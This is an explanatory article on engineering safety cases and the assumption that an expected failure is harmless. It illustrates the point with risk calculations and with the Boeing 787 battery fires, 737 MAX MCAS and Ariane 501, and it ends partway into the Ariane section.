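# Safety cases that assume one harmless failure and miss connected hazards

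## What a safety case is and how it treats failures

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. The organisation that builds or runs the system normally writes the safety case, and a regulator, a customer or an independent assessor reads it before deciding whether the system may go into service. Oil platforms, railways, nuclear reactors and aircraft have safety cases, and regulators have begun to require them for driverless vehicles.

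The definition limits a safety case to "a given use" and "a given environment", so a case for an insulin pump on a hospital ward doesn't cover the same pump in a child's school bag. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, trace these limits to Def Stan 00-56, a British defence standard. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles, took its own definition from the British standard.

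A safety case consists of a claim, evidence and an argument. The claim is a statement that can be true or false, such as "this pump is adequately safe for routine use". The evidence is the material that supports the claim, such as test results, calculations and inspection records. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. *Safety Case Development*, by Wilson, Kelly and McDermid, illustrates the difference between argument and evidence with a system that has two lanes, or parallel channels that do the same job. The argument is that two lanes are enough if they fail independently. The evidence is hardware calculations with acceptable failure rates, plus an analysis confirming that the lanes are independent. The failure rates alone would not be enough, because a second lane gives no protection against a single fault that disables both.

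*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) explains that the arguments in safety cases are mostly inductive, meaning that the evidence makes a claim probable but not certain. An assessor therefore has to judge both whether the evidence is sound and whether it supports the particular claim.

Many safety cases depend on the claim that when the system fails in the way its designers expect, little harm follows. For example, the car stops, the pilot corrects the problem, or the battery cell vents some smoke. The history of safety cases and the way engineers build them help show how much can rest on this claim.

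### Origins, and who requires safety cases for AI systems

Safety cases developed in response to industrial disasters. Hawkins names the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Flixborough chemical works explosion of 1974 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988. Lord Cullen led the public inquiry into Piper Alpha, and his report recommended that operators of offshore installations submit a safety case to the regulator. Operators now had to explain why their installations were safe, as well as comply with rules written by others. The practice has since spread to rail, road vehicles, nuclear power, aviation, medical devices and defence. The form of a safety case varies with each industry's laws and standards, and Wilson and colleagues found a common purpose but no definitive statement of what a safety case must contain.

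Among AI systems, the requirement is most concrete for driverless vehicles. On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum on vehicle standards adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems, the hardware and software that take over the whole task of driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). There are two versions of the rules because two separate treaties govern vehicle standards. Mondaq's *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, an analysis by the law firm Bennett Jones, explains how they differ. UN Regulation No. 185 is legally binding in places such as the European Union, Japan and South Korea, where an authority must approve a vehicle before anyone can sell it. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is for countries outside the treaty behind Regulation No. 185, including the United States, Canada and China,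 and has no legal force in a country until that country writes it into its own law.

Under both texts, the manufacturer submits a documented safety case that the system poses no unreasonable risk, and supports it with simulation, track tests and trials on real roads. The benchmark is a competent and careful human driver. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's reading of the draft technical regulation, calls the safety case the draft's "center of gravity". The draft sets no numerical pass mark for driving performance. It also requires manufacturers to monitor vehicles in service and use what they learn to refine their account of the hazards.

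The binding text is not yet in force. A notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, still describes Regulation No. 185 as a draft, which will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the contracting parties object within six months. That puts its start at the end of January 2027, which agrees with the date in The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). (UN News expected entry into force in "roughly one month", which can only be right for the non-binding text.)

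How countries will use the technical regulation is less certain. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), the US road safety regulator's request for comments, lists a valid safety case among the draft's requirements and explains that each country decides how to incorporate the text. Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not copy it into federal regulations. China looks more likely to build on it. In the meeting records that accompany GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the Chinese representative described a national regulation that starts from the UN draft and adds more detailed provisions.

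California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced state rules requiring manufacturers to prepare a structured safety case covering the vehicle's hardware, software and operations. Before they apply for commercial deployment, manufacturers must also complete 50,000 test miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one, or 500,000 miles in each phase for heavy vehicles. Some provisions took effect in April 2026, and the department is phasing in the rest.

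It is too early to count Britain among the jurisdictions that require a safety case under their own law, although it co-sponsored the UN technical regulation. The Automated Vehicles Act became law in May 2024, and the government's consultation *Automated vehicles* (2026) presents a draft statement of safety principles as the basis for deciding which self-driving vehicles may use public roads. Principles for judging safety do not amount to a duty to submit a safety case. CMS, another law firm, counts ten draft principles in its summary, *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, and expects the authorisation scheme to be running in the second half of 2027.

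### A small safety case in words

Hawkins works through a simplified case for an infusion pump that delivers controlled doses of insulin. The top claim is that the pump is adequately safe for routine use. The writer must first define these terms. A design document identifies the pump, and the user's guide defines routine use. "Adequately safe" means that the developer has reduced the risk from every hazard to as low as reasonably practicable, a British legal standard that requires developers to keep reducing risk until further reduction would cost far too much for the benefit.

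The strategy is then to make a separate claim about each hazard. Hawkins's example has three hazards. The evidence on each line below is invented to illustrate what an assessor might expect to find.

- **Top claim:** the infusion pump is adequately safe for routine use.
  - **Low blood sugar:** the risk that the patient's blood sugar falls below the safe minimum is as low as reasonably practicable. *Evidence:* tests of the dose limiter; an analysis of faults that could run the motor too long.
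  - **High blood sugar:** the risk that it rises above the safe maximum is as low as reasonably practicable. *Evidence:* tests of the blockage alarm; battery endurance results.
  - **Infection:** the risk that the patient catches an infection from using the pump is as low as reasonably practicable. *Evidence:* sterilisation records; trials of the instructions for changing the needle.

In a real case each of these claims would split again, into claims about the motor, the alarm, the software and so on, until every branch ended in a claim that a test or analysis could support directly. Hawkins also separates the argument about risk from the argument for trusting it, which he calls a confidence argument. For example, the risk argument includes the fact that the dose limiter passed its tests, and the confidence argument includes the fact that a competent laboratory ran those tests on the current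 version of the software.

The three hazards come from the **hazard log**, the project's running record of identified hazards. Engineers typically also use it to record what they have done about each hazard and what remains open. Wilson and colleagues describe the log as the main link between a project's different safety analyses, and often the only place that connects an early finding to the design decision it led to. Because the pump's argument goes through the log hazard by hazard, a hazard that nobody entered has no claim or evidence below the top-level claim.

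Prose arguments become hard to follow for anything bigger than a toy example, so engineers often draw them as a **goal-structured diagram**, most commonly in the Goal Structuring Notation. Claims appear as boxes called goals, and a strategy shows how a goal breaks down into smaller goals. Each branch ends in a "solution", which is a reference to a piece of evidence. Side notes hold the context, assumptions and justifications. According to Wilson and colleagues, the practical benefit is that an assessor who doubts an assumption or test result can follow the lines upwards to see which claims depend on it.

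### Failure, failure mode, hazard and harm

The analysis depends on keeping these four words distinct, though people use them loosely in everyday speech. *Arguing from Hazard Analysis in Safety Cases* (Gleirscher and Carlan, 2017) uses a simplified controller for passenger train doors as an example.

A *failure* happens when a part or function, such as a train's door controller, stops doing what it should. A *failure mode* is a particular way of failing. For example, the controller might register an open door as shut, or give no door position at all. A *hazard* is a state of the whole system that can lead to harm in some conditions, such as a train departing with its doors open. *Harm* is the injury itself, such as when a passenger falls out.

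None of these steps follows automatically from the one before. If the controller misreads the door while the train stands empty in a depot, nobody gets hurt. ISO 26262, the main standard on electrical and electronic faults in road vehicles, reflects this dependence on circumstances in its term "hazardous event", which Koopman and Widen summarize as a hazard combined with an operational situation. Some hazards also require more than one failure. In one branch of Gleirscher and Carlan's analysis, the train departs with open doors only if both the optical sensor that tracks the door and the additional infrared sensors are faulty. An engineer who looked at either fault alone could reasonably conclude that the other type of sensor would catch the problem.

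Whether a safety case covers an event can depend on how it defines hazard and harm. ISO 26262 ties its definition of a hazard to malfunctioning behaviour, but a hazard can also arise when nothing has failed. A companion standard, ISO 21448, adds hazards that come from gaps in the specification or from the technical limits of a system that works as intended, such as a sensor whose range is too short for the road. ISO 26262 counts only injury to people as harm, while UL 4600 uses the broader term "loss", which also includes damage to property and the environment and injury to animals.

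### How a severity class sets the level of protection

No developer can guard equally against every failure, so engineers grade failures by how much harm they could do. In aviation, the design team usually does this with a functional hazard assessment, before it has chosen particular parts. The team lists the system's functions and describes how the aircraft, crew and passengers would be affected if each function were lost, worked incorrectly, or operated when it wasn't wanted. It then assigns each of these failures a severity class.

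The same method works for the train doors. The functions in the table below follow Gleirscher and Carlan's example. The severity classes use aviation's names and are only illustrative.

| Function | What happens if it fails | Likely effect | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the door locked while the train moves | The door can open at speed | A passenger falls out | Hazardous |
| Open the door on request at a platform | The door stays shut | Passengers walk to the next door | Minor |
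| Allow manual opening after an emergency stop | The door stays shut | Passengers cannot escape a fire | Catastrophic |

A door that stays shut appears twice in the table, once as a nuisance and once as the worst outcome. The same physical fault, such as a jammed lock, might cause both, but the analyst had a different situation in mind when grading each one.

The class then determines how much protection the design needs. Certification guidance for large aeroplanes sets a maximum average probability per flight hour for each class. A minor failure condition should occur less than once in a thousand hours, a major one less than once in a hundred thousand, a hazardous one less than once in ten million and a catastrophic one less than once in a billion. In addition, no single failure may lead to a catastrophic condition, whatever its probability, so in practice designers tend to use duplicate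 sensors, independent channels and monitors that can shut a faulty part down.

The class also determines how much proof is required. Aviation software has levels from A, for software whose failure could contribute to a catastrophe, to E, for software whose failure has no effect on safety. Levels closer to A require more reviews and tests. If a team grades a failure as minor, the rules allow it to use one sensor where a higher class would require two, and to test the software less.

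Carmakers use a related scheme under ISO 26262, the Automotive Safety Integrity Level. Its three inputs are severity, exposure (how often the vehicle is in a situation where the failure would matter), and controllability (how readily the driver or someone else nearby could avoid the harm). A failure that could kill may still get a modest level if the situation is rare or most drivers would cope. Koopman and Widen note that controllability is potentially problematic for a vehicle with no human driver.

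In both schemes, the analyst assigns the grade before most of the detailed engineering is done. The grade depends on what the analyst expects to happen after the failure: what the rest of the system does, who is nearby and how they react. If the analyst expects little harm, the design gets less protection and the safety case needs less evidence.

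## How the argument that a failure is harmless is built

An analyst who expects a failure to do little harm relies on five premises. In the list below, F is the failure the designers expect, and S is the state F leaves the system in.

1. The system fails mainly in way F.
2. F leads to state S.
3. S does little harm.
4. Any response that S needs will come in time.
5. Nothing else relevant goes wrong along with F.

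The conclusion is that the system is safe enough. This reasoning can be called the benign-failure argument. For a driverless car, F might be the loss of a sensor, and S the car stopped with its hazard lights on. The response might be a remote operator or recovery crew moving the car. Premise 5 covers everything from a second sensor failing to a fire engine approaching from behind.

The conclusion needs all five premises, so a reader who doubts any one of them has no reason to accept it. The doubtful premise may be hard to find, though. Wilson and colleagues observed that a few key engineers often keep the assumptions behind a design in their heads, and that these assumptions never reach the safety case.

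### The evidence for each premise

Premise 2 is the easiest to test, because engineers can cause F on purpose. They unplug the sensor and see whether the car stops. They can also do a failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) on paper, listing the ways each part can fail and tracing the effects through the system.

The usual evidence for premise 3 is the functional hazard assessment, which depends heavily on engineering judgement. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US aviation regulator's guidance on assessing aircraft systems, adds that when a failure has complex effects, the manufacturer may need tests or simulation to confirm the severity class.

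Timing trials, written procedures and training records support premise 4. This evidence is less certain because it concerns how people behave. The FAA doesn't currently consider it feasible to quantify flight crew errors, but it expects manufacturers to examine what happens if the crew acts in time, acts late or doesn't act at all.

The evidence for Premise 1 is usually an FMEA and some service history. According to the FAA, an FMEA of individual components typically covers only the dominant failure modes, which may not be enough to rule out a catastrophe. An intermittent short circuit in the path of a monitored signal is the FAA's example of an obscure mode, and it can defeat the monitor meant to catch the fault. A manufacturer may dismiss a failure mode only if any knowledgeable, experienced person would conclude that it simply would not occur. The FAA doesn't accept a probability calculation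 as grounds for this, so the decision depends on judgement.

The concept of "assumption coverage" helps show how much the argument depends on premise 1. The researcher David Powell introduced the term in 1992, and slides from DISC (2004), a conference on distributed computing, use it for the likelihood that an assumption about failures holds in the real system. As an invented example, suppose a car stops safely in 99.99% of the failures that match F, but only 99% of its failures match F. The argument then supports a safe outcome in just under 99% of failures. Further tests of the stop can't raise that figure above 99%, because the other 1% of failures never trigger the behaviour under test.

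Premise 5 probably gets the least evidence. The tests for premises 2 to 4 normally begin with F alone, in a system that otherwise works, so they provide little evidence about which other failures tend to accompany F. No finite set of tests can establish that nothing else relevant will go wrong. Analysts often narrow the premise to make the work manageable. Gleirscher and Carlan, for example, left common-cause failures (two or more parts failing through one shared cause) out of their argument pattern "for sake of simplicity", while noting that variants of the standard methods can cover them. That omission is reasonable in a paper about how to structure an argument, but in a real safety case it would leave a large part of premise 5 unsupported.

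Rushby (2017), in *Assurance and Assurance Cases*, distinguishes two ways for a safety case to be inadequate. The evidence for a claim may be weak, for instance because there are too few tests, or a necessary claim may be missing, as when nobody entered a hazard in the hazard log. Problems with premises 2 to 4 tend to involve weak evidence, which a careful reviewer can notice. With premises 1 and 5, the claim itself may be missing, which leaves the reviewer nothing to question.

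### Fail-safe design and where the argument works

The benign-failure argument is a legitimate one and the basis of fail-safe design, in which engineers accept that parts will fail and design systems to limit the harm. In the FAA's version, the designer starts from the rule that no single failure may be catastrophic, then considers further failures on the same flight. The techniques include backups, separation between systems, and a "designed failure path" that directs the effects of a failure somewhere less dangerous. The FAA cautions that one technique is seldom enough.

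Railway signals are the classic case where the argument that a failure is harmless succeeds. A track circuit detects trains by passing a small current through the rails to a relay. A train's wheels divert the current, the relay drops, and the signal protecting that stretch of track turns red. A broken wire or a loss of power also drops the relay, so these faults have the same effect as a train. Rail Engineer, a trade magazine, gives the example of flooding that turns a signal red with no train present. Railway engineers call this a right-side failure.

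The other premises are also well supported. Drivers are trained to brake at a red signal and are expected to do so every day. Trains behind the stopped one also meet red signals, so the usual result is delay. Some risk remains if the signal stays red for long, because staff may then have to authorise drivers to pass it, which makes human error possible again.

Railways also keep checking premise 1. According to Rail Engineer, corrosion or contamination on the rails can make a train "disappear" from a track circuit. This is a wrong-side failure, one that leaves the equipment in an unsafe condition. The *safety strategy chapter 11* (2017) from the Office of Rail and Road, Britain's rail regulator, says signalling enshrines the principle of failing to a safe condition, but warns that wrong-side failures could still occur because fallible people design, install and maintain the equipment. Network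 Rail's *Signal Maintenance Testing Handbook* (2023) devotes a part to investigating them, with separate modules on track circuits, tester competence and protecting the line. The signalling standard EN 50129 has long required similar care at the design stage. SAI Global's *I.S. EN 50129:2003* (2003) lists a mandatory annex on identifying the failure modes of hardware components, along with example methods for analysing single and multiple faults.

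Aircraft brakes are a less familiar example. The FAA exempts certain single brake failures from its general rule on analysing failures, because another rule requires that they no more than double the aircraft's stopping distance. The FAA considers this limit safe enough, and reasons that brakes could fail in too many different circumstances for anyone to work out the consequences of each. But the exemption covers only the effect on stopping distance. If a broken hydraulic line also affects the ground spoilers, the wing panels that help to slow the aircraft after landing, the general rule applies again, so the manufacturer can use the benign-failure argument only to the extent that premise 5 holds.

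Engineers can also turn a harmful failure into a milder one. Wilson and colleagues describe an experimental braking system with two sophisticated algorithms and a basic one. A wrong value from either sophisticated algorithm alone could cause inappropriate braking. The design therefore requires both to "fail silent", meaning they send nothing when they fail, so that the system falls back to the basic algorithm. Because this makes the basic algorithm more important, the design calls for three redundant copies of it.

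### Why nobody can analyse every combination

The braking system also shows how quickly combinations of deviations become unmanageable. Its analysts applied six guide words, such as "late" or "omission", to each of 11 data flows to ask what would happen if the flow went wrong in that way. This gave 66 single deviations, which make 2,145 pairs and 45,760 triples. Some combinations are impossible, since a message can't be both early and late. But the analysts would still have to consider the rest at different speeds, loads and road surfaces, even in this small example with one function.

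An analysis that leaves out most combinations may still miss few hazards if the analyst chooses well. In the braking example, most of the hazards came from deviations in a single flow, the command to the brake actuators. Sometimes choosing is impractical. The FAA exempts emergency lighting and some evacuation equipment from its general analysis rule because so many factors can lead to an evacuation that nobody can determine the probabilities. Instead, it requires particular design features or reliability demonstrations for that equipment.

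Arguing that a failure is benign means deciding which conditions to leave out of the analysis. The argument goes wrong when the omitted conditions are both harmful and more common during the failure than at other times.

### The risk formula and its two shortcuts

Rushby defines risk as the severity of harm multiplied by how often it occurs. For a failure whose effects depend on the circumstances, the calculation has to be done for each set of circumstances and then added up:

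**R = λ · Σc P(c|F) · S(F,c)**

R is the expected harm over some period, such as a year, and λ (lambda) is the number of times F happens in that period. Each c is a possible set of surrounding conditions, such as a clear road or a road with an ambulance approaching. P(c|F) is the probability of those conditions given that F has happened, and S(F,c) is the harm F does in them. The plain S above is different and refers to a state of the system. Σc means the sum over every c, and together these sets of conditions must cover every case without overlapping.

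The benign-failure argument usually relies on one or both of two shortcuts. In the first, the analyst works out the harm in one condition, normally the most ordinary one, and uses that figure for every condition. The formula then reduces to the failure rate times a single amount of harm. In an FAA example of where this would mislead, a fluid leak that the aircraft can tolerate on an average-length flight may become critical on a longer one.

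The second shortcut is to replace P(c|F) with P(c), the probability of the conditions whether or not F has happened. This is correct if F and the conditions are independent. It also saves work, since general statistics on weather or traffic are much easier to find than statistics for periods during a particular failure. The FAA publishes probabilities for various operating conditions that manufacturers may use without further justification, but it warns them to make sure that the condition and the failure are independent, or to account properly for any dependency.

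An invented example shows how large the error can be. A company runs driverless taxis that stop in their lane when they can't continue. In an ordinary stop, the chance that the taxi blocks an ambulance is 1 in 10,000. The company's analyst uses that figure for all stops. But 10% of stops happen because of an emergency: smoke obscures the sensors, say, or a crash ahead closes the road. Ambulances are far more likely to need the lane at those times, and 1 in 50 of those stops blocks one. The true average is:

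(0.9 × 0.0001) + (0.1 × 0.02) = 0.00209

This is about 21 times the analyst's figure. Over 100,000 stops, the analyst would expect 10 blocked ambulances, but the company would get about 209. Of these, 200 would come from the tenth of stops that emergencies caused. Even if emergencies caused only 1% of stops, the average would be about three times the analyst's figure.

More testing wouldn't necessarily help. If the company tests on quiet streets with no emergencies, more tests will only make it more confident in the 1 in 10,000 estimate. An analyst who took the first shortcut and considered only a stop on a clear road would estimate that no ambulances would be blocked, however often the taxis stopped.

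### How a low severity class hides the error

A mistake of this kind can go undetected because a lower severity class calls for less checking. The table below compares how much safety analysis the FAA expects for each class with the number of objectives in DO-178C, the guidelines for aviation software. Rushby gives the number of objectives at each level and how many must be checked by someone independent of the developers.

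| Class | Typical safety analysis (FAA) | Software objectives (Rushby) | Of these, checked independently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Hazard assessment, and a review of the design and installation to establish independence from other functions | 26 | 5 |
| Major | Often service history or a qualitative assessment, with more for complex systems | 62 | 8 |
| Hazardous | Detailed analysis, usually with probabilities | 69 | 21 |
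| Catastrophic | Detailed analysis, usually with probabilities | 71 | 33 |

Suppose the taxi company uses a similar scheme and classifies "vehicle stops in lane" as minor. It tests whether the taxi brakes smoothly and switches on its hazard lights. It doesn't test a stop with an ambulance behind, because a minor failure doesn't justify the expense. It also doesn't pay for a second data link that would let a remote operator move the taxi when the first link fails. The tests it does run all pass, and the company cites them in its safety case as evidence that the classification was right. If it had classified the failure as more serious, it might have run the ambulance test, which would have shown that "minor" was too low.

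Investigators of the 2018 Lion Air crash described a similar effect in MCAS, an automatic function on Boeing's 737 MAX. According to their final report, as quoted by AirInsight, the "Major" classification meant that Boeing did not have to carry out an FMEA or a fault tree analysis, which works backwards from a hazard to the combinations of failures that could cause it. AirlineRatings reports that, because of the lower classification, Boeing also didn't examine repeated erroneous activations in a simulator.

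A higher class is only a partial remedy because, as Rushby points out, DO-178C is entirely about whether the software meets its specification and higher-level requirements. As of 2017, he knew of no aircraft accident or serious incident that investigators had traced to a flaw in software development, although some had implicated flawed requirements. If the company's requirement is "stop in lane", it could meet all 71 objectives and confirm only that the software stops in lane perfectly. To find the ambulance problem, someone has to question the requirement, which is more likely to happen in the hazard analysis or in realistic trials.

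The FAA's guidance contains safeguards against grading a failure too low. Manufacturers should update the hazard assessment as the design develops, and consider anything that would make a failure worse, such as bad weather or a crew already under strain. However, they need to consider combinations of these factors only if they expect the factors to occur together. An analyst who wrongly believes two factors are unrelated could therefore follow the guidance and still leave out an important combination.

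### How premises 2 to 5 fail

Premise 2 fails when F leads to S and then causes further failures. An overheating battery cell may vent smoke as the designers expected, but also heat the cell next to it, as in the Boeing 787 battery failures. The FAA calls the results "cascading effects" and warns that failures that are individually minor or major may be hazardous or catastrophic in combination. A test that ends once the system reaches S could miss the spread.

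The usual problem with premise 3 is the fallback, which is what the system does when it can no longer operate normally. Stopping protects a robotaxi's passengers from a crash at speed, but the stopped car may obstruct a fire crew. Protective devices can cause similar trouble. The FAA's list of events that can disable several systems at once includes overtemperature protection that disconnects more than one system. If one compartment overheats, each cut-out may work as designed and the flight crew still loses several systems.

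The response in premise 4 may come late or never. Smoke or a loss of communication can stop a crew from dealing with the failure that caused it. The FAA therefore wants a warning to come while the aircraft and crew can still prevent a catastrophe, and it treats the loss of that warning as a failure too. If the fault that stops a driverless car also cuts its data link, the remote operator may not know that the car needs help.

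Premise 5 fails most directly when two failures share a cause. Suppose a main system fails once in a million flight hours, and there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its backup has already failed unnoticed. If the failures are independent, the aircraft loses both systems about once in a billion hours, which meets the FAA's target for a catastrophic failure. But suppose water leaking into an equipment bay causes many of the main system's failures and often reaches the backup too, so the backup is out of action in 1 of every 10 main failures. The aircraft then loses both systems about once in ten million hours, a hundred times as often, even though the main system is as reliable as before.

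## Failures that spread and failures that share a cause

A failure can spread from one part to others, which engineers call propagation, or it can share a cause with the failure of the safeguard meant to contain it. Aerospace investigators have documented both patterns in projects whose engineers had specific reasons to think the expected failure was tolerable.

### Propagation: the Boeing 787 battery

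The Boeing 787 has two large lithium-ion batteries of the same model. One is the main battery, and the other starts the auxiliary power unit, a small engine that can supply the aircraft with electricity. Each battery holds eight cells in one case. If a cell gets hot enough, reactions inside it produce heat faster than the cell can lose it. This is called thermal runaway, and it can make the cell vent smoke and flammable electrolyte.

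*Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire* (2014), the US National Transportation Safety Board's final report on a 787 battery fire in Boston, describes two battery hazards listed in Boeing's functional hazard assessment. Boeing classified venting with fire as catastrophic, and venting without fire as hazardous, one class lower. It concluded that only overcharging could cause a fire, so it required protections that would keep overcharging to less than once in a billion flight hours. It included internal short circuits among the faults that would produce smoke but no fire.

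Much of the evidence for this came from a single test. In November 2006 GS Yuasa, the battery's manufacturer, drove a steel nail into one cell of a fully charged battery to cause a short circuit. The cell heated up and vented smoke. The neighbouring cells got warmer but didn't vent. Boeing concluded that a short-circuited cell would release only smoke, which the aircraft's ventilation could handle, and that thermal runaway would not spread to other cells.

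This conclusion then shaped the certification tests. The FAA had required a battery design that ruled out "self-sustaining, uncontrolled increases in temperature or pressure". However, NTSB (2014), a letter of safety recommendations issued before the final report, explains that Boeing and the FAA applied this requirement only to failures that would produce both smoke and fire. Because they believed only overcharging could do that, Boeing's certification plan didn't include a test that forced a cell into thermal runaway through a short circuit, which was the test most likely to contradict the conclusion.

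The 2006 nail test result was open to doubt. GS Yuasa had used a preproduction battery and hadn't grounded its case, which would be grounded on the aircraft. The test temperature was typical of the equipment bay in flight, well below the battery's 70°C operating limit. The companies told investigators they had done other nail tests, but the NTSB had no records of them to review. In the same month as the 2006 test, a development battery caught fire at the company that made the charger. The suspected cause was an internal short circuit followed by the overcharging of at least one other cell. In response, GS Yuasa and Thales, the Boeing contractor that had hired GS Yuasa, redesigned the battery so it could interrupt abnormal charging.

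On 7 January 2013, cleaners found smoke in a Japan Airlines 787 parked at Boston. One cell in the auxiliary power unit's battery had short-circuited, and thermal runaway had spread to the other seven. A mechanic saw two flames at the front of the battery case. Nine days later, the main battery of an All Nippon Airways 787 failed during a climb over Japan. The crew landed at Takamatsu, where four passengers suffered minor injuries in the evacuation. The FAA then grounded the US 787 fleet.

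#### What later tests found

Investigators in the United States and Japan repeated the nail test under different conditions. The NTSB ran two tests in 2014. The Japanese investigation of the Takamatsu event, described in the Japan Transport Safety Board's *Emergency Evacuation Using Slides* (2014), included three more.

| Test | Case grounded? | Battery temperature | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GS Yuasa, 2006 | No | About 10–15°C | One cell vented |
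| NTSB | No | 70°C | All eight cells failed |
| NTSB | Yes | 11–14°C | One cell vented, with arcing to the case |
| Japan Transport Safety Board | Yes | 70°C | Failure spread to several cells |
| Japan Transport Safety Board | Yes | 30°C | Failure spread to several cells |
| Japan Transport Safety Board | No | 30°C | No spread |

Every test in which the failure spread had either a hot battery or a grounded case, and the 2006 test had neither. The Japan Transport Safety Board thought grounding was very likely the deciding factor at Takamatsu. A swelling cell touched a metal bar in the grounded case, large currents flowed through the case, and the resulting arcs helped the failure spread.

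The cool, grounded test complicates this explanation. Its ground wire melted within 30 seconds of the cell venting, which stopped the current, whereas the wire on the Boston battery survived. Nobody repeated each combination enough times to measure how often the failure would spread, but the tests show that it could, including at a temperature well within the battery's limits.

The temperature limit was doubtful. Boeing had set it at 70°C, the same as for nickel-cadmium batteries on other aircraft. In tests for the NTSB, the lithium-ion cells began to generate their own heat at about 62°C.

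Venting may also have created a hazard outside the battery. The Japan Transport Safety Board found that the contactor, a switch that connects the battery to the aircraft, had opened unexpectedly, very likely because of the venting. The Board therefore asked for the risk of losing all electrical power to be reassessed. An analyst who treated venting only as a source of smoke would have no reason to examine that risk.

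Boeing's redesign added insulation between the cells, a sealed steel enclosure around the battery and a duct to carry smoke and gas out of the aircraft. The enclosure is meant to contain a failure of the whole battery, so safety no longer depends entirely on confining a failure to one cell.

#### How far off the predicted rate was

Boeing had predicted less than one smoke event in 10 million flight hours. The fleet had two with fewer than 100,000 hours, as Skies' *NTSB identifies origin of 787 battery fire* reported. At Boeing's rate, the expected number of events in 100,000 hours is 0.01. If events happen independently and at a constant rate, the probability of two or more is:

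1 − e^(−0.01) × (1 + 0.01) ≈ 0.00005

That is about 5 in 100,000. The NTSB later put the fleet's total at under 52,000 hours, which reduces the probability to about 1.3 in 100,000. A third event had occurred by January 2014, and the Japan Transport Safety Board counted three in under 250,000 hours. The chance of three or more in that time is below 3 in a million.

These probabilities slightly overstate how surprising the events were, because people counted just after an event. But two events in 52,000 hours is still about 385 times the predicted rate, so bad luck is a poor explanation.

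The prediction came from about 14,000 industrial cells that GS Yuasa had built to a similar design, none of which had failed. Statisticians can still estimate a maximum failure rate from such a record. After T hours without a failure, the maximum rate is 0.92/T at 60% confidence, the level used for the 787 battery, and 3.0/T at 95%, so the stricter level would have raised the estimate only about threefold.

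The larger error was probably treating the industrial cells as a guide to cells on an aircraft. The NTSB found no documented comparison of the two kinds of cell's uses and operating environments. Industrial cells, for instance, don't go through repeated changes of altitude.

Cold may also have contributed to the failures. All three events happened in January to aircraft based in Tokyo, although less than a third of the world's 787s were based in Japan at the time of the last event. In laboratory tests, the cells heated up much more when they discharged near or below freezing. Neither investigation could establish exactly what caused the short circuits. If cold contributed, a freezing night could weaken both of an aircraft's batteries, making the second less useful as a backup.

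### Shared cause: MCAS on the 737 MAX

In both fatal crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, a faulty sensor activated an automatic function and also set off a series of alerts. Boeing had considered the unwanted activation but assumed that pilots would recognise it and respond correctly.

Boeing added the function, MCAS, because the MAX's larger engines tended to push the nose up at a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air). MCAS countered this by moving the stabiliser, the horizontal surface at the tail, to lower the nose. A high reading from one of the two angle-of-attack sensors was enough to activate it. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS moved the stabiliser again five seconds later.

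NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) reviews how Boeing assessed unintended activation. Boeing classified it as "major", two classes below catastrophic, based on the assumptions that pilots would readily recognise the problem and could counter it without exceptional skill or strength. Boeing also assumed that they would immediately retrim the aircraft to relieve the force on the controls. If the nose-down movement continued, they were expected to follow the procedure for a runaway stabiliser, which includes switching off the electric trim.

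Boeing used these assumptions for all its models, and they were consistent with FAA guidance, which said to assume that pilots would act immediately.

Boeing also tested the pilots' response in a simulator, moving the stabiliser as fast and for as long as MCAS would. The pilots could see the trim wheel turning, feel the extra force on the control column and notice the nose dropping. But Boeing didn't simulate the fault that would activate MCAS, because it wanted to evaluate the response "regardless of underlying cause".

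In the accidents, the false reading that triggered MCAS also made it much harder for the pilots to respond. It activated the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall. The captain's airspeed and altitude readings also stopped matching the first officer's, and the crews received alerts about both. The stick shaker started around take-off, but MCAS could activate only after the crew had retracted the flaps, so the pilots were already dealing with a stall warning and unreliable instruments when the nose began to drop.

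The NTSB compared three flights with this fault, and the crews responded differently on each:

- **The Lion Air flight before the accident:** the crew countered several MCAS movements, then switched off the electric trim. They switched it back on, the problem returned, and they switched it off again. They worked through three checklists and landed safely using manual trim.
- **Lion Air flight 610, 29 October 2018:** MCAS moved the stabiliser more than 20 times in about six minutes. The crew countered each movement until the last few, which they countered only partly. All 189 people on board died.
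- **Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, 10 March 2019:** the crew appear to have switched off the electric trim, but the aircraft was still trimmed nose-down and they had to keep pulling on the column. Shortly before impact the trim was apparently on again, and MCAS lowered the nose once more. All 157 people on board died.

The first crew's landing is some evidence for Boeing's view that pilots could handle the failure, but the "major" classification required them to do so reliably. A major failure may happen up to once in 100,000 flight hours. If crews failed to recover in one case out of ten (an invented figure), failures at that maximum rate would cause one crash every million hours, a thousand times the rate allowed for a catastrophic failure. The FAA's separate rule that no single failure may be catastrophic would also apply, since one sensor's failure started the sequence.

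The NTSB based its findings on preliminary accident reports and acknowledged that system design, training and the pilots' earlier experience can all affect how a crew responds. It mainly criticised the assessment method. Boeing began its test with the stabiliser already moving, so it couldn't discover what else the sensor would affect. An analyst who started with the sensor and traced everything that used its reading would have been more likely to find those other effects.

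### Shared design: Ariane 501

Two components can also fail together because they contain the same mistake. On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and broke up about 40 seconds after the start of its flight sequence. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Ariane 501 Inquiry Board, 1996) traced the accident to the rocket's two inertial reference systems, which measured its orientation and movement. One was active, and the other ran as a backup that the main computer would switch to if the active unit failed. The two units had identical hardware and software.

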